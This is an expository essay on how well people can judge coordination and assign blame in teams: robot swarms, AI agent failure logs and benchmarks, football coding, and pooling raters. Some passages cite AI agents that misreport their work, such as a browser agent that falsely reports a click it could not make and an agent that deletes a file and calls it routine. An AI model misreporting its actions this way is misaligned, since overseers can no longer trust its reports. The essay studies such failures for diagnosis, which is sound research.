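An operator has to act on what they see as well as judge it. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can control the fan-out. Brown and colleagues describe the principle behind the usual model of it, which is that an operator can't spend longer on the other robots than any one robot can safely go without attention. Let IT be the interaction time, which a robot needs from the operator at each visit, and NT the neglect time, for which it then works acceptably alone. With F robots, the operator has to visit the other F − 1 within NT, so the largest possible fan-out is

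$$F = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT}$$

If each visit takes 20 seconds and a robot can then work alone for two minutes, one person can handle 1 + 120/20 = 7 robots.

This calculation treats the robots as separate jobs. Suppose the operator also has to check how each robot's work fits with that of every other robot, and each check takes five seconds. With seven robots, a visit takes 20 + 6 × 5 = 50 seconds, so visiting the other six takes 300 seconds, but only 120 are available. With four robots, a visit takes 35 seconds and visiting the other three takes 105, which fits. With five robots, visiting the other four would take 160 seconds, which is too long. Judging coordination would therefore reduce the fan-out from seven to four, even though each robot is as capable as before.

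Hunt and colleagues note that fan-out varies too much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour to have a universal value. The fan-out model also assumes that robots do worse the longer they go without attention, but swarms that showed neglect benevolence sometimes did better.

### One commander, a hundred vehicles

The best-known test of a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA in which teams sent swarms of drones and ground robots into mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's two commanders during the final exercise in November 2021. Each commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model, and could not see the vehicles directly. On the day official visitors came, one commander sent out 103 different vehicles,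 some of them simulated.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a firm yes. Their main evidence is the commanders' workload, which software estimated every five seconds from sensor recordings of heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, were in the overload range. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

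The 3% is weak evidence of how workload changes with the size of a swarm. The 12 shifts with data had between 26 and 190 vehicles, and two commanders shared the largest. Overload was most frequent in a shift with only 26 simulated vehicles, at 9% of estimates, compared with 8% on the visitors' day. The commander's tasks seem to have mattered more than the number of vehicles. The estimates also leave out much of the effort of watching, which one commander considered the largest part of the work. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one drone.

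The study shows that the commanders could keep up with the swarm, but nobody asked them to rate how well the vehicles worked together or checked whether they could tell. They could keep up because software did most of the coordinating. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the system could pick suitable vehicles and plan their routes. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a "play" and makes small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football.

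Some of the heaviest workloads came when the commander needed to know what individual vehicles were doing. On the visitors' day, the workload estimate peaked while the commander was working out which drones were still blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their task or been knocked out of the exercise. The longest overload that day lasted over three and a half minutes, as the commander tried to find out how many vehicles were still active. Judging the quality of the teamwork would have required at least as much information as answering these simple factual questions.

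The commanders could also keep giving orders without an accurate picture of the swarm. One recalled that the team kept assigning tasks when communication problems delayed the display by at least half a minute. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A supervisor can therefore have a manageable workload and still be unable to judge the swarm's behaviour.

### Can group summaries solve the problem?

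However, an observer may not need to follow 80 agents or check 3,160 pairs if they can see the group as a single thing. Ensemble perception lets people take in a crowd's average heading at a glance, and Walker's operators steered a swarm about as well when they saw ellipses instead of all the robots. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest counting how many swarms, rather than robots, one person can manage.

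*Ensemble perception during multiple-object tracking* (Alzahabi and Cain, 2021) strongly supports part of this reply. In the study, 32 people followed clusters of two, four or eight dots among other clusters of the same size. Average accuracy was about 90% whatever the size of the clusters. The number of clusters mattered much more. People chose the right ones 98.5% of the time when they had to follow two, 95.7% with four and 75.8% with six. When there were six targets among twelve clusters, someone who followed four and guessed the other two from the remaining eight would be right 75% of the time, so the limit again appears to be about four. But four clusters of eight contain 32 dots, far more than anyone could follow individually.

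The advantage depended on the dots staying close together and moving alike. In a second experiment, people followed four clusters of four dots. They identified 87.5% of the clusters completely when the dots were close together, but 33.4% when widely spread. In a third experiment, the dots in each cluster also moved individually. Complete identifications fell from 81.3% with no individual movement to 22.8% with the most, and people increasingly mixed up parts of different clusters.

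This is a serious limitation for judging teams, because members of a good team often spread out and do different things. The two search robots did best when they took separate rooms, which would make them harder to see as a unit. A display can group vehicles for the observer, as the OFFSET system did by giving those with the same tactic a common colour. The observer can then see which vehicles are supposed to be working together, but still has to find out whether they are.

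Recent swarm studies haven't settled whether handing over the details to the system removes the scaling problem. *Fluidic Body* (2026) describes a system in which a person steers robots by moving a virtual fluid with one hand. The effort should stay the same however many robots there are, but the researchers used only 16 and acknowledge that they haven't shown this. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm through an AI language model while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin response. They were under less strain when the swarm completed its tasks without them than when a task failed and they had to step in. Handing over the details therefore seems to make supervision easier mainly when the swarm doesn't need help.

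Summaries can also hide faults that a supervisor needs to see. When one robot stops, the group's average speed falls by 20% in a team of five but by only 1% in a team of 100, which a supervisor would probably miss. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators often still wanted access to individual robots to diagnose faults, even when a summary reduced their workload. A better display could also mark the slowest robot, but its designer has to know beforehand to look for slow robots. That display would not reveal that two robots moving at full speed were searching the same room.

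## Can people tell which member caused a team's failure?

People can struggle to assign blame in a team because they may overlook the member who caused the failure, or because there may be no single member who did. For example, a supervisor who notices that two robots have searched the same room may not be able to tell which one to correct, even with a perfect record of their movements.

### What makes one member responsible

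The simplest test of blame is whether the team would have succeeded if this member had acted correctly and the others had done what they did. It works well when there is one fatal mistake. But suppose one AI agent copies a wrong figure into a report, and another saves the report in a format the client can't open. Correcting either mistake alone would still not give the client an accurate report they could open, so by this test neither agent caused the failure.

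Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a rule that handles such cases:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{1 + N}$$

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before a member's act decides the result. For the agent that copied the wrong figure, N is 1, because if the format had been right, the figure alone would have decided whether the report was any good. That agent's responsibility is therefore 1/2, and the same reasoning gives the other agent 1/2. An agent that makes the only fatal mistake has an N of 0 and a responsibility of 1.

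Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a vote. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one supporter's vote could change the result, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

These numbers need not add up to a fixed total. In the robot search, sending either robot to room two would have fixed the problem, so both robots have a responsibility of 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a fixed total among the members. It credits each member with the average improvement from correcting that member when the members are corrected one at a time in random order. Sending the first strong robot to room two raises the share of objects found from 49.5% to 90%, a gain of 40.5 percentage points. Sending the second one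 as well puts both robots in room two, and the share falls back to 49.5%. Each robot is equally likely to go first, so each has a Shapley value of (40.5 − 40.5)/2 = 0.

One reasonable rule therefore holds both robots fully responsible, and another holds neither responsible. The rules disagree because the right action for each robot depends on what the other does, so "correcting" a robot has no fixed meaning. In the report example, where each agent has a correct action whatever the other does, the Shapley value also gives each agent one half.

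Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what a member knew. In another of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullet bears all the responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an AI agent that trusts a colleague's false report may be responsible for a failure without deserving much blame. A judge has to know what the agent had been told in order to tell the difference.

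### How people share out blame

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow such rules. In *Spreading the Blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), people played a game with three computer players. Each player counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, and after each round people rated how responsible each player was for the team's result. The game's three versions combined the players' answers into a team result in different ways. People's ratings changed with the version, and Chockler and Halpern's rule predicted the ratings better than the other models tested.

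However, people also consider how many ways a member's act could have decided the result, which the rule leaves out. Suppose a team succeeds only if Ann and Bob both do their parts and at least one of Cat and Dan does too, and all four fail. Ann's act would have decided the result if Bob and either Cat or Dan had succeeded. Cat's act would have decided it if Ann and Bob had succeeded. Each case requires two other changes, so the rule gives both Ann and Cat a responsibility of 1/3. But there are two possible pairs of changes for Ann (Bob and Cat, or Bob and Dan) and only one for Cat.

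*Finding Fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) found that people blamed a member more for a team's loss when there were more ways in which that member could have become decisive. They also blamed a member more if a teammate had succeeded but the team needed both of them to succeed, and less if the successful teammate could have substituted for that member.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) added a second factor, how important to the team a member seemed before anyone acted. A model with both factors explained the paper's new results and those of earlier studies.

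So people roughly follow the rule, and they depart from it in systematic ways. This is more encouraging than the evidence on coaches' memory, but the task was easier. The experimenters told people how the team's result depended on each member and showed them what each member had done. Someone investigating a real failure has to work out both. The experiments also can't show that people blamed the right member, because they compared people's judgments with a rule for sharing blame, and such rules can give different answers, as in the example of the two robots.

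### Three experts and one log

The logs of AI teams often leave the blame unclear, even though they can record every message and action. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team in which an agent called the Orchestrator plans the work and another called the WebSurfer uses the browser. The Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to click on a control that did not exist. The WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues think it would be wrong to blame only one of the two agents.

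That log comes from Who&When, a collection of 184 failure logs released in 2025. For each failure, annotators had to blame one agent and the earliest "decisive error", a step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per log between them. They were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels, and their first answers differed in about 20% of cases, which they settled by discussion.

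In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) let their experts disagree about what caused a failure. For their collection of logs, MP-Bench, they hired three people with five to more than ten years of experience in AI, after an interview and a trial with sample logs. Each expert read all 289 logs alone, marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, and gave a reason and a better action for each. Logs from hand-built teams averaged 33 steps and took about 31 minutes each, while logs from automatically generated teams averaged 8 steps and took about 14 minutes. The whole job took about 346 hours.

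Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. So when one expert blamed a step, another expert picked at random agreed about 48% of the time.

The experts were probably not guessing. If their choices were unrelated, the second expert would blame the steps the first had blamed just as often as any other steps. To reach 48% agreement by chance, the experts would have had to blame nearly half of all the steps they read, or about 16 in a typical hand-built log.

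The experts may also have applied different standards, like the viewers who disagreed about how much order counts as "swarming". Two experts might both understand what happened, but a strict one might mark two steps in a log and a lenient one eight. The lenient expert would then mark many steps that nobody else blamed. In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance about which perspective to take, so their figures combine disagreement about standards with disagreement about the cause.

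*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement for TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures. Before the annotators discussed their answers, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 for the agent to blame and 0.64 for the step. Agreement on the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps, and two annotators who blame different steps may still blame the same agent. It is unclear how many logs these figures are based on, because Chen and colleagues write that they divided the logs evenly among three annotators, but alpha can only be calculated from logs that at least two people read.

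The results from the three collections can't be ranked against each other, because annotators had to pick one step in Who&When and TraceElephant but could pick any number in MP-Bench. In all three, however, annotators with relevant experience often disagreed about where a failure began, even with a written record.

### Why it is easier to name the kind of failure

People agree much more when they only have to say what kind of thing went wrong. MAST, a 2025 classification of AI team failures, has 14 kinds, such as agents withholding information from each other or failing to check the result. Its developers derived the kinds from 150 logs and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between annotators. Those annotators already knew the definitions well, because they had refined them in rounds of labelling and discussion. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 for people who classified failures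 on a software engineering benchmark.

People are often good at recognising kinds of failure. An annotator can see in the log, for example, that nobody checked a calculation. But to call this the cause, the annotator also has to judge whether the team would have succeeded if somebody had checked, and the log has no record of such a run.

The same kind of failure can also occur at several steps. For example, a team might fail to check a figure at step 12 and then fail to check the final answer at step 19. If one annotator blames step 12 and another blames step 19, they disagree about the location but agree on the kind of failure, which both would call "failure to check".

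That agreement might not tell a developer what to repair. MAST's developers found that failures to check appear frequently even in successful runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues more generally that a label based on a finished log can't separate a cause of failure from something that occurred alongside it. If 60% of failed runs and 60% of successful runs contain an unchecked calculation, annotators could label every such calculation correctly without learning why teams fail.

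Some kinds of failure are probably harder to identify than others. The categories in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) include agents that state facts without confirming them and agents that don't ask about conflicting requirements. To judge these, an expert has to notice what an agent should have said but didn't.

### Mistakes, or several right answers?

Who&When's procedure treats disagreement as something to resolve, because each failure is supposed to have one decisive step. Several answers can be right at once, according to In and colleagues. In their example, one analyst expects a team to search the web first and blames the step where it started writing code. Another thinks it was fine to start with code and blames a later step. The analysts read the log equally well but have different ideas of how a good team would do the task.

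Both views are plausible, but they lead to different predictions.

| Test | If disagreement is mostly error | If several causes are equally right |
|---|---|---|
| The same expert reads the log again weeks later, without seeing the first answer. | The expert often blames a different step. | The expert mostly blames the same steps. |
| Experts get more time and a fuller record. | They move towards the same answer. | They still differ, and can explain why. |
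| The team runs again after someone corrects a step that only one expert blamed. | It usually fails again. | It succeeds about as often as after a correction to another expert's step. |

An expert could reread 50 of the longer logs in about 26 hours, at 31 minutes each. If experts often contradicted themselves, at least part of their disagreement with each other would be error. But consistency wouldn't prove that they were right, because someone who always blames the planner would do so both times, even when another member was at fault.

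Some evidence already suggests that a fuller record would help. The Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it had been told. Chen and colleagues estimate that this missing information prevents developers from reliably assigning blame in at least 21% of the cases. For example, when an agent doesn't use a fact, the reader can't tell whether it had received that fact. Some disagreement therefore arises because experts make different assumptions about the missing information, and they can't all be right about what happened.

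Ma and colleagues found evidence for both views when they rechecked 29 Who&When cases, in which AI teams had tried to answer questions that require research and reasoning. They considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the team had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could have had its own decisive error. In five, poor coordination between agents made the blame ambiguous. These problems fit the view that there is more than one right answer. But in seven cases, some of which also had one of the other problems, they found no clear error at the step the annotators had agreed on. Either the annotators or Ma and colleagues had probably misread those logs.

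In and colleagues offer another argument that more than one step can correctly be blamed for a failure. When they ran the same AI model on a log several times, it picked different steps, much as the human experts did. This is weak evidence, because they had set the model to vary its answers at random, and a model that was guessing would also give different answers. Their human data are more persuasive because the experts gave reasons, but In and colleagues ranked steps by how many experts blamed them and did not rerun the teams to see which corrections worked.

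Some of the dispute is about definitions. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 7. Who&When's definition puts the blame on step 5, the earliest step at which a correct action would have saved the task. TraceElephant's definition puts it on the step at which failure becomes inevitable. Chen and colleagues explain that the team could still recover until the checker missed the error, so they would blame the checker at step 7. Two annotators who each apply a different definition correctly will disagree about every such log.

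A shared definition would remove this kind of disagreement, but only by convention. Li and colleagues, for example, told the annotators of their safety logs to choose the label most central to the chain of causes when several seemed plausible. This rule makes labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that the other causes mattered less.

### What agreement after discussion shows

The annotators of Who&When and TraceElephant discussed their differences until they agreed. Chen and colleagues required consensus instead of a majority vote, then had annotators check each other's labels. Discussion can correct mistakes, for instance when one annotator points out a message that another missed.

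But because the procedure continues until everyone agrees, the published agreement will be 100% whether or not the labels are right. Suppose three annotators each have a 70% chance of finding the true cause, independently of each other, and there are only two candidates. The agreed label will be right about 78% of the time if they all adopt the majority's answer, but 70% of the time if they adopt the answer of the most confident person, who is no more accurate than the others.

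The labels from before the discussion are therefore more informative than the final ones, because they show which cases were hard. A developer who sees only the final label might rewrite an agent that two of the three annotators had at first thought blameless.

### Running the team again with one step corrected

Researchers can sometimes test whether a particular agent's step caused an AI team's failure by restoring the team to the point just before that step, correcting it and letting the agents continue. Nobody can rerun a football match this way, so a coach who blames a defender has to imagine how play would have continued.

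In Ma and colleagues' method, software picks out a step that may have caused the failure, edits the plan or instruction given there, and reruns the task. These edits turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed causes, depending on the tasks, and left the rest undecided. Sometimes different edits could each repair the same failure. This is the best evidence that some failures have several right answers, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the log.

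However, a successful repair doesn't prove that the corrected step was a mistake, because a new plan can work around a fault elsewhere in the team. If a browser agent can't scroll through long pages, sending it to a shorter page will save the task, but the planner's original instruction may have been sensible.

A failed repair can also mislead researchers. Ma and colleagues rule out a suspected cause if the team carries out the correction and still fails. In the example of the wrong figure and the unreadable format, this test would clear both agents, because fixing only one fault isn't enough. To catch such cases, researchers would have to correct steps in pairs, and a log with 33 steps has 528 pairs. Ma and colleagues also measure whether a correction brings the team closer to success, which could show that one of two faults has been fixed.

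AI agents also vary from run to run, so a team may succeed after a correction by luck. Suppose a team succeeds in 30% of reruns after an irrelevant correction and in 70% after a correction to the real cause, and an investigator initially considers the correction equally likely to be either kind. After one successful rerun, the chance that the correction fixed the real cause is 70%. After five successes in five reruns, it is nearly 99%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns a step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Where steps interact, it divides the effect among them using the Shapley value. The method's validation so far covers only artificial cases with known causes.

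A team restored to an earlier moment may not behave as it did the first time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored this as well, every copy matched the original.

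Copies that share a fault can therefore agree perfectly and still be wrong, as human annotators can. The differences didn't change the final result in any of the 24 cases, and the test used a fixed program instead of an AI model, so it doesn't show how often earlier studies reached the wrong conclusion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that researchers measure how closely an unedited rerun matches the original before interpreting an edited one.

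They also point out that editing an agent's message may not undo what the agent has already done. If an agent deleted a file and then reported the deletion as routine, correcting the report leaves the file missing. A rerun from that point tests only the effect of the report. To test the effect of the deletion too, researchers have to start the rerun before the file was deleted.

Chen and colleagues used a more limited rerun that stops three steps after the correction. They did not expect one repair to guarantee success in a long task, so they checked only whether the team's behaviour improved over those steps. With this check, software named the same step as the annotators in 33.3% of cases, up from 30.3%. The result can't show whether the annotators were right, because their labels were the standard for comparison.

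Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by causing the failure themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the beginning of successful runs exactly and then inserted an error. They kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gave them 12,326 failures in which they knew the agent and step responsible, which they used to test AI models.

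Researchers could use the same logs to measure how often people find the true cause, which the human studies don't measure. They could show experts a sample without revealing the inserted errors, and compare their answers before and after discussion. If experts mostly found the inserted error but still disagreed about ordinary failures, that would strengthen In and colleagues' view. If they missed it and agreed on another step, that would be direct evidence that consensus can be wrong.

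An inserted error is simpler than many failures that occur naturally. The selection ensures that each log has at least one decisive mistake and that the rest of the team was on course to succeed. An expert who can find that mistake might still not know which agent to correct when the Orchestrator asks for an impossible click and the WebSurfer falsely reports making it.

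## Do set questions and pooled raters make judgements reliable?

The experts who read the logs of failed AI teams had no instructions about what counted as a cause, and they often blamed different steps. Supporters of structured judging would expect more agreement if every judge looked for the same things and answered the same narrow questions. They would also expect pooling the judgements to cancel out many of the remaining mistakes. Researchers have tried both set questions and pooling with football teams, simulated crowds and robots. Set questions seem to raise agreement a great deal, but the effect on accuracy depends on the kind of mistakes judges make.

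### Coding football play

*System of tactical assessment in Soccer (FUT-SAT)* (Costa, Garganta and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for coding football from video. In its standard test, two teams, each with three outfield players and a goalkeeper, play for four minutes on a small pitch. An observer then assigns the players' actions to ten tactical principles and marks each action as done well or badly.

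| Attacking principles | Defending principles |
|---|---|
| Penetration: take the ball towards the goal line | Delay: slow down the opponent with the ball |
| Offensive coverage: support the player with the ball | Defensive coverage: stand behind the delaying player as support |
| Depth mobility: run between the last defender and the goal line | Balance: react to attackers' movements so that they don't outnumber the defence |
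| Width and length: spread out to enlarge the space in play | Concentration: protect the most dangerous space |
| Offensive unity: move the last line up to support the attack | Defensive unity: shrink the space that opponents can use |

Most of these principles concern how a player's movement fits with everyone else's, so FUT-SAT captures more of a team's coordination than a count of completed passes would. Software also draws reference lines on the video, including a circle five metres around the ball, so the observer doesn't have to estimate distances by eye.

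Moreira, Albuquerque and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Cognitive and Motor Dual-Tasks during Small-Sided Games Impact the Tactical…*, had 24 under-13 players play three-a-side games normally, while doing sums, while memorising letters, and while balancing a basketball on a cone. Observers recoded 10% of the games three weeks later to check reliability. Kappa was 0.77 between observers and 0.92 between the same observer's first and second codings. Coaches who interpreted match video without a coding system had a kappa of at most 0.24. The gap is very large, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

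The check covered only 10% of the games, which is about three games, or ten minutes of play. It also did not measure how stable the scores are. Across the four versions of the game, players' scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.54. The extra tasks caused some of that variation, but observers may learn little about how someone usually plays from three minutes of football, even when they agree almost perfectly about what they saw.

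The scores did fall when the researchers made good play harder. Players performed 64% of their actions well while doing either mental task, 56% while balancing a basketball on a cone, and a higher share with no extra task. This is some evidence that the scores are valid, although anyone who coded the video could see who was carrying the basketball and may have expected that player to do worse.

*“REOFUT” as an Observation Tool for Tactical Analysis on Offensive Performance* (Aranda, González-Ródenas and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for coding a team's whole possession instead of one player's action. The tool has 31 dimensions, such as where the possession starts, how closely opponents press and whether it ends in a chance. To test it, the main researcher spent 40 hours over four weeks training a second observer who already had an advanced coaching licence and a master's degree in sports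 science. The two then separately coded one match with 128 possessions.

Their kappas ranged from 0.758 to 0.979 and were at least 0.8 on 26 of the 31 dimensions. Kappa was 0.925 for the number of passes, but 0.779 for the number of passes that got past an opponent. It was 0.959 for where on the pitch a possession ended, but 0.813 for where it ended relative to the opponents' formation. In both pairs, agreement was lower, though still good, on the question closer to how players' positions fit together.

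### What the codes leave out

High agreement on coded acts does not show that the total score measures how good a team is. Costa and colleagues checked FUT-SAT in four ways. Players found the test acceptable, experts approved the categories, observers agreed with each other, and the scores correlated with coaches' ratings at more than 0.63. A correlation of 0.63 means the two share about 40% of their variation. However, coaches' ratings are the kind of judgement that structured coding was supposed to improve on, and none of the four checks used match results.

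Barquero-Ruiz, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric Validation of the Tactical Assessment Instrument in Football*, criticise FUT-SAT for combining behaviours into an index, because a coach who sees a low score can't tell which behaviour caused it. They also argue that an assessment has to cover small groups and the whole team as well as individual players. They validated their alternative, TAIS, with 592 children. It distinguished between players from schools, community teams and clubs, so its codes reflect some real difference between the groups.

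Another problem with TAIS is that many of its definitions depend on what happened next. A shot is "appropriate" if it finishes between the goalposts or wins a corner. Zonal defending is appropriate if the opponents fail to advance or shoot. A shot that goes in off the post is therefore appropriate, and one that bounces off it back into play is not, even if both players struck the ball equally well. Trained observers would agree on both codes. Outcome bias is usually a judge's error, but here it is part of the definition, so better training can't remove it.

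The standard setting can also exclude aspects of teamwork such as the division of roles. *Is the Field Test of FUT-SAT a Better Experimental Design* compared defenders, midfielders and forwards in the three-a-side test and found no difference in how many actions they performed or how often they succeeded. With so few players, every player has to fill every role, so a test like this can't show whether a full team divides its roles well.

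Some individual codes are linked to results. Abreu, Aburachid and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of implicit vs. explicit Instructions on tactical performance*, cite a study in which 49% of balls won back in the opponents' half led to a shot and 8% led to a goal. They also cite one in which teams' movements were less coordinated in matches they lost. Losing may have caused the poorer coordination, however, because a team that falls behind may abandon its formation to chase a goal.

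To validate a total score, researchers would have to show that teams with higher scores go on to create better chances than their opponents. REOFUT records how each possession ended, so researchers could check this, but only 16 of the 128 possessions in the test match produced a scoring chance. To tell which combinations of codes matter, they would need to code many matches, with two highly trained people coding at least some of them.

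### Asking people about one thing at a time

In STRIDE, the system that scored recordings of the Lyon festival crowds, an AI model reads a description of a scene and writes at least five questions about how a crowd there should move, such as whether people should gather near a light show. It also sets a range of acceptable answers. A program then calculates speeds, directions and spacing from the trajectories, so nobody has to judge these by watching.

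People still have to check whether the expected answers are sensible. Ni and colleagues paid 50 online annotators to do this for 350 questions about 56 scenes. Annotators agreed with STRIDE's answer 80% of the time (kappa 0.730) and with each other 66% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.698). Alpha can be higher than raw agreement if it gives partial credit for near misses. The same paper's breakdown by type of crowd gives 77% agreement between annotators, so the exact level is uncertain.

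Annotators agreed more with STRIDE than with each other, a pattern that random mistakes would produce. If two annotators each independently give STRIDE's answer 80% of the time, they will both give it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and will occasionally agree on another answer, bringing the total close to the reported 66%. STRIDE's answers therefore seem to be near the consensus, with individual annotators differing from it in different ways. The same figures could arise if the consensus were wrong.

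The recordings from Lyon help to rule out the possibility that annotators share a false idea of how festival crowds behave, because real crowds scored highly against their own descriptions. Researchers can rarely record riots and evacuations, so they have less to check those judgements against. Ni and colleagues used some measurements from real crowd disasters to set the expected ranges, but annotators who have mostly seen fleeing crowds in films might still share a false idea of how people flee.

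Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MultiWorldBench*, asked raters to watch the behaviour itself. They tested world models, AI systems that generate video of a world in response to actions. Here the world was a two-player version of the game Minecraft. The question was whether both players' views showed the same world. If one player destroys a block, for example, it should also be gone when the other player looks.

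Raters compared videos from two systems on one of ten dimensions at a time. They had instructions on what to look for and what to ignore, such as sharper textures. Without knowing which system had made which video, they chose "A better", "tie", "B better" or "cannot judge". Each of the 300 comparisons went to three raters, who had first done 30 practice trials and discussed their mistakes. The researchers also inspected 20% of the answers in each batch and had another person redo the batch if more than 10% of the inspected answers were wrong.

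The "cannot judge" option keeps guesses from being recorded as judgements. Suppose a rater can see the relevant block in only 70 of 100 comparisons, and gets 90% of those right. If the rater has to guess between A and B in the other 30, overall accuracy will be about 78%, and nobody will know which answers were guesses. If the rater can answer "cannot judge" in those 30, the remaining 70 answers are 90% accurate. But the 30 left out may be the ones that matter most, such as those in which the players are far apart.

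Across ten dimensions, the correlation between people's rankings of the systems and the automatic scores averaged 0.95. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because there were only four systems and one was the real game, which won almost every comparison. If both rankings put the real game first and ordered the other three at random, the correlation would still average 0.6, close to the lowest of the ten correlations, 0.63. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the three raters agreed.

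Their design shows how to ask a precise question about two agents at once, but the question is whether the views are consistent, not whether the players work well together. Two players who keep undoing each other's work could receive a perfect score if both views showed the same events.

### What a majority can and can't correct

The case for pooling goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his result in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of raters choose between two answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

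$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds the chances of every result in which more than half of the raters are right. If five raters are each right 60% of the time, three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if p is above one half and zero if p is below it.

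Whether raters make independent errors matters as much as how accurate each rater is. Suppose the better team also looks tidier in 70% of comparisons, and each rater judges these correctly 75% of the time. In the other 30%, the worse team looks tidier, and each rater is right only 25% of the time. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall, but the raters tend to be wrong about the same comparisons. The table shows how often the majority is right in this case and in two cases with independent errors.

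| Number of raters | Independent errors, each right 60% of the time | Independent errors, each right 45% of the time | Right 60% of the time on average, but misled by the same teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% | 66% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 70% |

In the last column, accuracy stops at 70% however many raters take part, because the majority is almost always wrong about the misleading teams. The level of agreement doesn't reveal these errors, because on average three quarters of the raters choose the same team in every comparison, whether that team is better or worse. Outcome bias can have the same effect if all the raters know the score, since it pushes them all towards the winner.

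### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

A simple majority also wastes information, because it gives a careless rater the same vote as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. It works in four steps:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
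2. Compare each rater's answers with this guess, and estimate how often the rater gives each answer when each possible answer is true.
3. Work out the probability of every possible answer again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This may look circular, but the pattern of agreement does contain information about accuracy. Take two raters who are right with probabilities p and q, whichever answer is true. If their errors are independent, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

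$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

Suppose Ruth is right 90% of the time, and Sam and Tom are each right 60% of the time. Ruth agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions and disagrees on 42%, a difference of 0.16. Sam and Tom agree on 52% and disagree on 48%, a difference of 0.04. Someone who knows only these rates can work out Ruth's accuracy, p, by multiplying her two differences and dividing by the third, which gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. This equals (2p − 1)², so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 0.9, which matches the 90% we assumed.

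These estimates can overturn a majority. If Ruth prefers the left-hand team and Sam and Tom prefer the right-hand team, the odds that Ruth is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, assuming that, before anyone voted, each team was equally likely to be the better one.

The method fails when raters share errors. Suppose Sam and Tom both judge teams by how tidy they look. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree on 90% of questions. The same calculation puts their accuracy at about 95% and Ruth's at 59%, so Ruth, the best rater, appears to be the worst. The pooled answer will be right only 64% of the time, compared with 90% for Ruth alone.

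The method also has to assume that raters generally do better than chance. If Ruth were right 10% of the time and the others 40%, all three agreement rates would be the same as in the original example. Nobody could tell from the answers alone that the raters were wrong more often than right.

### Pooled judgements as training data

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested a related method that also estimates raters' accuracy from how their answers vary together. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, comparing clips of a walking robot. Weighting raters by estimated accuracy beat a simple majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The weighting helped most when some raters were much more accurate than others.

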